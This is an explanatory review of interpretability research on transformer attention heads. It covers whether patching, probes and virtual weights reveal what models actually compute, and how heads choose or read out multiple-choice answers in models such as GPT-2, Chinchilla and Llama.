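Patching a whole component is often too coarse to test a role, so researchers patch single directions. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching along the trained direction may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

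Makelov and colleagues show how with a toy network that takes a number $x$, stores it as the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is again $x$. The first entry doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. We can run the network on 1, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and replace this vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the component from a run on 5.

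1. The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the patched direction is (2, 2, 0).
2. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the patch had found where the network keeps its input.

The patch leaves the third entry, which had carried the signal, at 1. It reads the difference between the inputs from an entry that the output ignores and writes part of that difference into the dormant entry.

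Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John hands something over, so that the next word should be "Mary". Some heads encode the position of the name to avoid, and later heads use this information to direct their attention. The researchers trained a direction in an MLP layer that sits between these heads and that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit gap between the two names, while patching the layer's whole hidden activation widened the gap by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the patch removed only 13.5% of the gap.

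A direction trained in the residual stream did much better. It removed 140.7% of the gap, so it reversed the preference on average, and it still removed 127.5% without the part that the relevant later heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result by other means. When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect, so a successful search can't be evidence of what the layer learned.

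Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, and that a faithful description of a distributed representation may include those directions. They apply the test to the toy network's third entry, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the part that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of the full patch's 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third entry.

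That figure depends on how the remaining piece of the direction is used. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans. With Makelov and colleagues' method, the third entry is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the output of so small a network depends on a single direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in either form.

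Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The trained MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts almost half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) as a co-author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

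Tanyel and Ayvaz have since put the dispute in more general terms. If the effects of orthogonal parts add up, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect. By this reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer must have had an opposing effect of roughly 55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that one could describe the layer as two parts that normally cancel, but thought it unlikely that a model would learn such an exact cancellation. Whether or not one accepts that description hardly matters for a claim about the layer's role, because in both cases the layer as a whole does not supply the position signal in an ordinary run.

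Tanyel and Ayvaz also trace much of the excess to the training objective. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction in the final state with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Patching along that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the input, the patch's effect came close to that target across fourteen models. Inside the network, directions trained in the usual way had excess effects at most of the sites, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Most of this excess passed through later attention. A trained patch can therefore redirect a reading head from a site where the model's own state does not, so anyone who reports such a patch should also report the whole-state patch.

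### Decodable quantities that the output does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested a similar gap for information that a researcher reads from the state without changing it. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

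With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the digit is 15. The formula suggests four steps: compute the power, divide, round down and take the remainder. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base held out of training.

Linear probes (simple readouts trained on the network's states) seemed to find the stages, but they could also decode much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights. At the token for $D$, a probe recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly at the start of the trained network, and at layer 2 a probe explained 96% of the variance in the quotient. A probe on the raw inputs explained only 50%.

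To test what the output positions read from the $D$ token, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values those positions read there with ones from another prompt, leaving the token's own state unchanged. Suppose the other prompt has $N = 100$ and the same $B$ and $D$. Its rounded quotient is 6, so if the output positions used the quotient stored at the $D$ token, the answer should change from 15 to 6. Across the prompts tested, the answer never changed when the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When it differed only in $D$, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore read the digit position from the $D$ token and did not use the quotient stored there.

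Blocking attention to the token at selected layers supported the same conclusion. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73%, although the quotient remained easy to decode at later layers. A search for a sufficient set of attention routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly separately. With only those routes, accuracy was 93.4%.

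Darade and Thorat refute the claim that the $D$ token computes the quotient and passes it on. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the network may still perform some version of the staged calculation there. Similarly, in a multiple-choice circuit, a decodable "C" at some position doesn't show that a later head reads it. Testing that requires patching the connection between the position and the head.

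### Large weights that do no work

Some researchers would prefer to identify roles from the weights, without running the model on particular prompts. Multiplying the matrices along a path gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one unit on another. A large virtual weight from a head's output to a later head's query may be evidence of redirecting, but it may also be a by-product of fitting many connections through a residual stream with few dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied such by-products in toy models, when no one had yet measured their effect on the training loss in a trained transformer.

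In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. The largest weight from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", to any output token was to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse.

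They gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight scores below zero. Effectiveness estimates how far the weight moves the output probabilities, in either direction:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, $p$ is the model's output distribution and the average runs over training text. A large push on a token that other paths have made very improbable hardly changes this variance. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from the same token. Ranked by effectiveness, the correct continuation "E" rose to second place.

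Large weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose strongest weights pointed to the beginnings of Chinese characters. A feature for line breaks in code was harder to interpret. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which made it look like a position detector, but position also reached it through attention with nearly the opposite sign. The two inputs added up to an almost constant value, so analyzing either path alone would have given the feature the wrong role.

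Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so most of the apparent connections did very little. But nearly half of a random sample helped on average, which leaves tens of millions of weights to explain in a one-layer model. The model also had no normalisation, and measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much compute even at this size. In a large model, virtual weights can help researchers choose which connections to test, but assigning a role to a connection still requires an intervention on text where both of its ends are active.

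## In multiple-choice questions, do attention heads choose the answer or read out a choice already made?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce the letter that labels it. An attention head that matters for the answer could help choose the option by comparing the candidates, or it could read out a choice made elsewhere in the model by only looking up the matching letter.

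### Four groups of heads in Chinchilla

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found that producing the answer's letter was hard in itself. They gave Chinchilla models of different sizes exam questions with five worked examples in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32% when they compared the probabilities it gave to the answer texts, but only 26%, about chance, when they compared those it gave to the letters. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 65% with the texts and 68% with the letters. They also wrote questions that required no knowledge, only matching a given word to one of four options. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, and only the largest could pick the right one.

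Lieberum and colleagues tested the largest model on six subjects in which it did well, so that gaps in its knowledge would not interfere with the search for the responsible components. They used direct logit attribution, averaged over 128 questions, to identify the 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that account for most of the direct contribution to the right letter's logit. They then copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another question with a different right letter. The model mostly switched to the letter from the first question, so the 45 together were nearly enough to determine the answer. They also found several components that only establish that the answer should be a letter, and set these aside.

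They next looked at where each head attended from the opening bracket. They weighted the attention by the length of the value vector at each position, because a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell into four groups with blurred edges:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
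- Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed label, whichever option is right.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt.

One letter head can't find the answer alone, though several together might. Most of the 13 MLP layers were similarly specialised, strongly raising one or two letters when those were right but doing little for the others or even lowering them.

Lieberum and colleagues used the name "amplification heads" for a hypothesis, that these heads strengthen information already present at the end of the prompt. They based it on the heads' late position in the network and on their attention pattern. But a head with this pattern might also bring new information to the bracket from the tokens just before it, which would be reading out. Switching the preference that the heads receive would distinguish amplifying from reading out.

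### How a correct letter head finds the letter

The correct letter heads interested the researchers most, because they seemed to follow a general method. One of them, in layer 40, had the largest direct effect of any component. For the Marx question, where the right answer is C, the method would work as follows.

1. MLP layers strengthen the identity of each letter at its own label, so that the state at "C" carries "C" in a form the later heads can copy. They do this in the same way whichever option is right.
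2. Heads called content gatherers, in layers 19 to 26, including the layer-24 head with the large total effect, attend from the bracket to the end of the right option's text, "capitalist ideology", and bring information about that option to the bracket.
3. A correct letter head forms its query from the state at the bracket. One part of the query appears to pick out labels of any kind, and another part specifies which label.
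4. The query matches the key at "C", so the head attends there.
5. The head's OV circuit copies the letter and raises its logit.

Under the definitions used so far, the content gatherers redirect and the correct letter heads read out. The evidence for the content gatherers' role is preliminary. Patching their outputs into the queries of the correct letter heads changed which label those heads attended to, but Lieberum and colleagues did not work out how the content gatherers find the right option.

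They had better evidence that the correct letter heads do not choose. They split each query $q$ and each key $k$ into an average over many questions, written with a bar, and a deviation from it, written with a tilde. The attention score, up to scaling and position terms, is then

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \tilde q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \tilde k .$$

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't favour one label over another. The term $\bar q \cdot \tilde k$ would favour the right label if that label had a feature that the head responded to on every question. The term $\tilde q \cdot \tilde k$ can favour the right label only if the query changes with the answer. Over 1,024 questions, only this last term indicated the right letter. The labels therefore had no general feature marking the correct one, and the query already specified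 which label to fetch.

This is plausible because a token's state can depend only on the tokens before it. Each label comes before its own option, so the state at "C" can't contain anything about the socialist revolution, but it could contain something about options A and B. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that one head in layer 30 used such information to work partly by elimination.

After the researchers subtracted the averages, three directions held roughly 65–80% of the variation in each head's queries and keys. Four points need at most three directions once their average is removed. The keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one per label. The queries pointed towards the matching corners but were more scattered, perhaps because the model's answer was sometimes uncertain. When the researchers computed the attention from these three directions alone and patched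 it into another run, it had the same effect as the full attention.

These directions might encode the letter C or "third item in the list", so the researchers varied the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no real difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual labels, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed roughly the right way but were shorter, so they matched less strongly. With the labels 1 to 4, the whole model did poorly and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute. An informal check suggested that the numbers were still available at their positions but that the heads hardly attended to them. The directions therefore encode partly the position in the list and partly the letters A to D, and the heads' role is established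 only for prompts with those letters.

### The winning option before its letter

If the query already specifies the third label, an earlier step must have selected the third option. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for this step in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used easy school science questions and a task in which the model only had to repeat a colour given in the question.

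They trained linear probes to predict the winning letter (A, B, C or D) from the states at the line break after the last option and at each token of the closing "Answer: (". At the line break, the probes succeeded in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the later tokens, they succeeded only in late layers.

In ordinary prompts, the third option is always labeled C, so these results don't show whether the probes detected the letter or the option's place in the list. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while keeping the options in order, and did not retrain the probes. If the revolution is still the third option but is now labeled A, a probe that detects the letter should output A, and one that detects the place of the winning content should still output C, the class it learned for third place. The probes tracked the content at the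 line break and the letter near the bracket. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects a winning option and later binds it to a letter.

An intervention in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supports the same order. The benchmark uses pairs of prompts that differ in both the right answer's place in the list and the letters used as labels, so patching in the place leads to a different answer from patching in the letter. Distributed alignment search separated the place from the letter in many layers. These patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found trained directions more trustworthy than inside an MLP layer.

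### Does a successful probe show that the model has decided?

Wong and colleagues tested whether the model uses the winner that their probes had decoded. They took a prompt whose letters or contents they had swapped, and replaced part of its state with the matching part from the original prompt, changing only what the winner probe reads. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the original letter's logit was fully restored. The score was negligible at the line break after the last option and at the word "Answer", and rose sharply only at the bracket, where it exceeded 1.

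So the probe could decode the winner at the line break, but changing it there barely affected the answer. Darade and Thorat found much the same for the stored quotient in their networks. The model may also keep this information at other positions, or in directions the probe misses, so the null result doesn't rule out that the model reads the line break. Still, the probe alone can't show that the model has made a decision.

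A probe can also perform the comparison that it seems to detect. Suppose the state at the last line break holds a separate score for how well each of the four options fits the question. A four-way probe can pick out the highest score even if no part of the model has compared them. Also, when a model answers correctly, the right option is the chosen one, so a probe trained on such questions can't show whether the state holds evidence about the right answer or a choice already made. Questions that the model gets wrong would be more informative, because a record of the choice should match the model's wrong answer.

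Wong and colleagues got a much larger effect by patching a simpler signal at the end of each option, where they had trained a second probe to detect whether the option just read was correct. Suppose white is option A, grey is option B, and white is correct. Swapping the two colours changes the answer to B. They copied the probe's reading from the end of line A in the original prompt to the end of line A in the altered one, and did the same for line B. This gave grey, now at A, the mark of a correct option and removed it from white. In the Llama model, the patch restored 75% of the original answer's logit, and 87% when they had swapped the letters instead of the colours. The figures for Qwen were 38% and 45%.

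When Wong and colleagues matched the lines by colour instead, copying white's mark onto white, the effect ranged from −28% to 5%. They take the contrast to mean that the signal is tied to the letter. But a mark that meant only "this option fits" would produce the same pattern, because white is the right colour in both prompts, so copying its mark from one to the other changes little.

Such a mark can't be a complete choice for every question. The end of option A comes before the text of B, C and D, so a mark there can mean only that A fits the question, not that it fits better than the others. If exactly one option fits, as in the colour task, a head that attends to the marked line reads out a choice already made. If several fit to some degree, the model must compare them, and the softmax of an attention head could do this. For example, if the head's attention scores for the four lines were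 3, 1, 0 and 0, it would give the best option 81% of its attention. That head would complete the choice, although earlier components had scored the options.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, argue that heads in the middle layers choose the answer. Their "select-and-copy" heads match a query at the end of the prompt against a key at the end of each option. For 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers took the option with the strongest match in a single head as an answer. These answers were often more accurate than the model's own. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 39.2% of questions correctly without worked examples, while its best head reached 64.0%.

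The option the head matched often differed from the model's answer, so the match isn't the model's decision. The match score also leaves out the position encoding that the head normally applies, so it is the researchers' measurement rather than the head's actual attention. Zeroing all the select-and-copy heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced accuracy to near chance, so the heads matter in that model, but this result doesn't show whether they compare the options or fetch one that earlier layers had marked.

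*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for copying. It examines models that switch to a wrong option after reading a persuasive passage. A few "decision heads" in the middle layers accounted for much of the switch. In Llama-3 8B, the state at the end of each option already encoded that option's identity before the main decision head read it. When Sun and colleagues passed the average state for an option through the head's OV circuit, the result pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the head's usual output for that option (cosine above 0.99). The head therefore copies the option it attends to, and the choice depends on what directs its attention.

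Sun and colleagues compare these heads with Chinchilla's and find them closer to the content gatherers than to the correct letter heads, because they attend to the ends of the options, not the labels. Another of Wong and colleagues' patching experiments on the Llama model is consistent with this. They swapped the letters of two options in the prompt, then replaced the whole state at the end of each of the two with the state for the same content from the original prompt. This fully restored the original letter, even though the prompt still showed the new label. The state at the end of the option must already have carried the letter, so a later head could read it there without attending to the label. In such a model, one head could complete the choice and deliver the letter in one step, whereas Chinchilla seems to use two kinds of heads.

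### Ten heads in small and large models

Many of these accounts centre on a few heads, and most of the detailed experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how much of an effect a fixed number of heads carries in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used a different task, in which the model answers a yes-or-no question and that answer then influences its answer to another question about the same thing.

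For example, the model might have to say whether chess is a sport and then whether chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as the model's own, once as Yes and once as No, so the two versions differed in exactly one token. The effect of that token, called the coupling, is

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{No}),$$

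where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of answering Yes. A positive $\kappa$ means that the first answer pulls the second the same way. A negative one means that it pushes the second answer the opposite way. There were 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

To find the heads that read the earlier answer, Armstrong estimated each head's effect by multiplying the change in its output between the two versions by the gradient of the second answer's log-odds. He ranked the heads on half of the topics and tested them on the other half. He ran the No version but replaced the outputs of the ten top-ranked heads with their outputs from the Yes version at every position after the first answer. The table gives the share of the coupling that this reproduced in some of the models, where 1 means all of it. It also gives the coupling that remained when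 he knocked out the same ten heads.

| Model | Share carried by ten heads | Share left without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.07 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.06 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.15 |
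| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 0.56 |

In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads accounted for a share of the coupling between 1.06 and 1.44. A share above 1 means that the remaining heads together contribute negatively, so knocking out the ten left a negative coupling. In the two largest models, ten heads accounted for only 0.28 and 0.40. Ten random heads accounted for at most 0.10 in any model.

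The ten-head share doesn't fall steadily as models get larger, and size isn't the only thing that affects it. The tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters has a lower share than those with 14 and 32 billion. Its base version has the same number of heads but a share of 1.06, so further training alone can spread the effect over more heads. Armstrong had no base models above 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these data whether large base models also spread it. He ran the two largest models with 4-bit weights, but this probably matters little, because the share changed by at most 0.05 in five other models that he ran with and without 4-bit weights.

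Ten heads make up about 3% of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B but 0.2% of the 5,120 in Qwen2.5-72B, so a fall in their share of the effect doesn't mean that the effect involves most of the network. The gradient ranking is also only an approximation, and a better search might find ten heads that account for more of the effect.

The signal that the heads read lay mostly along one direction. Armstrong removed a single direction, the same for all topics, from the state across a band of layers, and at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. But heads could read this signal with opposite signs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt from "survey respondent" to "helpful assistant" raised the proportion of pairs with positive coupling from 12% to 81%. The ten heads chosen under the survey prompt carried −0.70 of the coupling under the assistant prompt.

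These shares were measured on yes-or-no answers inserted into a conversation, not on option letters, so they can't be transferred directly to multiple-choice circuits. But they do make a clear reading head in a small model weaker evidence that a large model has a similarly dominant one. Tulchinskii and colleagues found single heads in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters whose match scores predict the right option well, but a head can predict the answer while contributing only a small part of the total effect on it. Lieberum and colleagues give a more complete account for Chinchilla, because they patched the 45 components together and measured how much of the behaviour this restored. The correct letter heads were only one group among the 32 heads, and patching their attention alone restored less performance than patching all 45 components.

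## What decides which option a reading head attends to?

A reading head's OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, so another component can change which option is copied by redirecting the head's attention, without writing anything that favours an answer.

Suppose a head at position $t$ can read one option at position $i$ and another at position $j$. Leaving out normalisation, the ratio of its two attention weights is given by

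$$\log\frac{A_{tj}}{A_{ti}} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_i).$$

A component can change which option this head attends to by altering either the query or a key. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the state at $t$ alters the query and changes the log ratio by $\delta^\top W_{QK}(x_j - x_i)$. This works only if the two keys already differ in some way that $\delta$ can pick out, such as their position in a list. Adding $\delta$ to the state at $j$ alters that option's key and changes the log ratio by $x_t^\top W_{QK}\,\delta$. If this change is positive, the head attends more to option $j$ relative to option $i$, whatever option $i$ contains.

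### Stopping a head from copying the wrong name

The classic case is a circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced backwards from the output in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In their task, which Makelov and colleagues later used, a sentence names Mary and John, then has John giving something to someone, and the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

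Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 contributed most directly to that lead. To test whether they copy, Wang and colleagues passed the early state of a name through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads would copy John equally well, but they promote Mary because they attend to her name, with an average weight of 0.59.

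To find out what directs this attention, the researchers used path patching, which replaces a head's output only where a chosen later component receives it. The replacement outputs came from sentences with three unrelated names. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through the name movers' queries. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called these four "S-inhibition heads" because in a normal run they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence.

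The S-inhibition heads could do this by passing on the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that either left each signal unchanged or inverted it to indicate Mary, and some that made the name signal irrelevant. They then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences. The table gives Mary's resulting lead over John in logits.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
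|---|---|---|
| Original (avoid John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (avoid Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the name signal alone halves Mary's lead, while inverting the position signal alone puts John ahead. The two effects are nearly additive. The lead is roughly $2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$, where $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{name}}$ are 1 for an original signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for an unrelated name. When both signals were inverted, the name movers attended to John and copied that name instead of Mary, even though their weights hadn't changed.

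The S-inhibition heads get the position signal from earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". This suggests that repeating Mary's name too should cause more errors, and it did. With an extra sentence about Mary just before John hands something over, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

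The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the average lead, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. With some sets removed, the circuit's lead differed from the model's by as much as 3.09 logits. Removing all three name movers lowered the model's lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

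### One direction between the heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how the S-inhibition heads pass their signal to a name mover in *Talking Heads*. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction of the state and writes to another. In each S-inhibition head, one or two parts wrote in directions that the name mover's QK circuit reads unusually strongly. Deleting the strongest of these parts from one head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

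The researchers then replaced one S-inhibition head's output with a multiple of the vector that its strongest component writes. Increasing the multiple made the name mover head avoid one of the two names, and decreasing it made the head avoid the other. Which name it avoided depended only on their order. The vector came from the model's weights and contained no information about the sentence, so it must act as a pointer to a position that works for any two names.

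Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions from one sentence into another, which removed 97.5% of the logit gap between the names and changed the predicted name in 35% of cases. Removing nearly all of the gap leaves the names about level on average, so the prediction need not change in most cases. A direction trained for this purpose did somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the gap and changing the predicted name in 45.1% of cases. But Makelov and colleagues' warning about trained directions applies less to directions found in the weights.

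A single direction can control which of two names the head attends to, but it isn't enough for a longer list. In another task, the prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one, and the model had to supply the missing object. Moving along a single direction made the name mover attend only to the first or the last object. With three directions, the researchers could make it attend to any object in a short list, because each object had its own region of the three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented.

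Placing the signal in the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects and to about 51% for eight, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy for four. The researchers used the right answer's position in the list to choose the region, so the gain shows that the name mover can retrieve the right object when the signal points to it. The gain is weaker evidence that crowding in this space causes the model's own errors.

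### Signals in queries and signals in keys

Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries. They expected the keys to matter less, because the right name comes too early in the sentence for its state to contain much about the task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that this depends on the order of the names. For each prompt, they split the inputs to a head's query and keys into contributions from earlier components along single directions. They then removed the most important contributions until the head stopped attending to the token in question.

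In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a pair, and an S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, so the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the same name mover responds to more general signals about parallel structure. Its query signals in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

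A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the descriptions in GPT-2 Small passed a statistical check, so they are tentative. The difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions. The name mover reads out a name in both kinds of sentence, but the signals that direct its attention differ between them.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) separates the parts of attention more cleanly in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It examines heads that read letters from the panels of an image. Replacing these heads' keys with those from a different image left the model's answer unchanged in 93.2% of cases. Replacing their values instead made the model answer with the letter from the same panel of the other image in 93.7% of cases. The keys therefore identify a place in the image, and the values supply the letter found there.

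A reading head's queries select the place it attends to. When the model had to list several letters, replacing the queries of 32 heads with those from another run moved the second answer to the panel that the other run was about to read in 88.2% of cases. Patching random heads had no effect. For the first letter, the same kind of patch worked in only 46.1% of cases, so these heads' queries explain less about how the model starts a list than about how it continues one.

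### How a persuasive passage changes the answer

Sun and colleagues give the most complete account of redirecting in multiple-choice questions. They used 489 factual questions, each with nine short appeals that argued for the same wrong option by logic, credibility or emotion. For example, an appeal might praise Christopher Columbus as a navigator when the right answer was Ferdinand Magellan. On questions that a model answered correctly without an appeal, appeals led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma 3 and 63% for OLMo 2, with Llama 3 and Qwen3 in between.

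To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on the persuasive prompt but replaced one head's output with its output from a prompt that had a neutral sentence instead of the appeal. In Llama 3, doing this to head 24 in layer 17 (L17H24) raised the right option's probability by 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. They then replaced only a head's attention over the list of options and kept the values from the persuasive run. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the right option's probability.

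| Model | Decision head | Whole output patched | Attention only patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |

Restoring the attention alone produced 70–89% of the full effect. An appeal therefore affects these heads mainly by changing what they attend to. The rest of the effect may come from changes in the values or from attention to text outside the options.

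The output of L17H24 forms four clusters, one per option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three principal components explain 84.54% of its variance, and a fourth adds only 1.88%. For the other decision heads, the first three explain about 70% to 81%. The output jumps from the right option's corner to the corner of the option the appeal supports when the appeal succeeds, and stays where it was when the appeal fails. Patching only the first three components of L17H24's output raised the right option's probability at least as much as patching the whole output, and patching the rest had almost no effect.

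One would expect the tetrahedron from a head whose OV circuit copies one of four distinct vectors. The jumps may also look cleaner than they would on typical questions, because the researchers excluded near ties, keeping only cases where the winning option led by at least ten percentage points both with and without the appeal.

Chinchilla's correct letter heads also have a tetrahedron, but it is in their queries and keys, and these heads attend to the labels. The decision heads attend mostly to the line break at the end of each option. Their tetrahedron is in what they copy, and a much simpler signal seems to determine where they attend.

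Sun and colleagues looked for this signal by approximating the head's attention scores with a single direction $u_q$ on the query side and a single direction $u_k$ on the key side:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_q^\top W_{QK}\,u_k\big)\,(u_k \cdot x_j).$$

The first two factors are the same for every option and their product is positive, so the option with the largest value of $u_k \cdot x_j$ gets the most attention. The researchers call this value the routing feature. In the Marx question, an appeal for option D could change the answer just by raising this value at the end of line D.

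To test the feature, they removed it from all the keys and then set it to eight standard deviations at the end of one option. The model chose that option in 56% of cases in Llama 3 and between 76% and 90% in the other three models, where a change with no effect would give 25%. The same procedure with random directions gave almost exactly 25%, as did changing the values instead of the keys. The feature therefore has some control over attention. But Llama 3 often chose another option even after this large change, so the feature alone doesn't determine the answer.

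Sun and colleagues conclude that the decision heads "route, rather than reason". This is true of the heads' OV circuits, but the heads still seem to take part in the choice. Like the marks that Wong and colleagues patched, the routing feature at the end of an option can't depend on later options, so at least part of the comparison between options must happen in the decision head's softmax.

### Where the routing feature comes from

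To trace the feature further back, Sun and colleagues made a second version of each appeal, replacing the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". They kept the versions for which the model returned to the right answer, then exchanged attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions, one layer at a time. The layers that most affected both the answer and the routing feature were generally several layers before the decision heads.

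These effects depended largely on the decision heads' attention. When the researchers held that attention fixed, swapping the earlier heads' outputs changed the answer much less. Copying only the altered attention into an otherwise unchanged run reproduced much of the change. This is strong evidence that the earlier heads change where the decision heads attend.

It is less clear whether a few earlier heads do all of this. In Llama 3, swapping the outputs of a small selected set of these heads together closed 72% of the difference in the right option's probability when the outputs came from the original appeal, and 46% in the other direction. In Qwen3, the figures were 32% and 26%.

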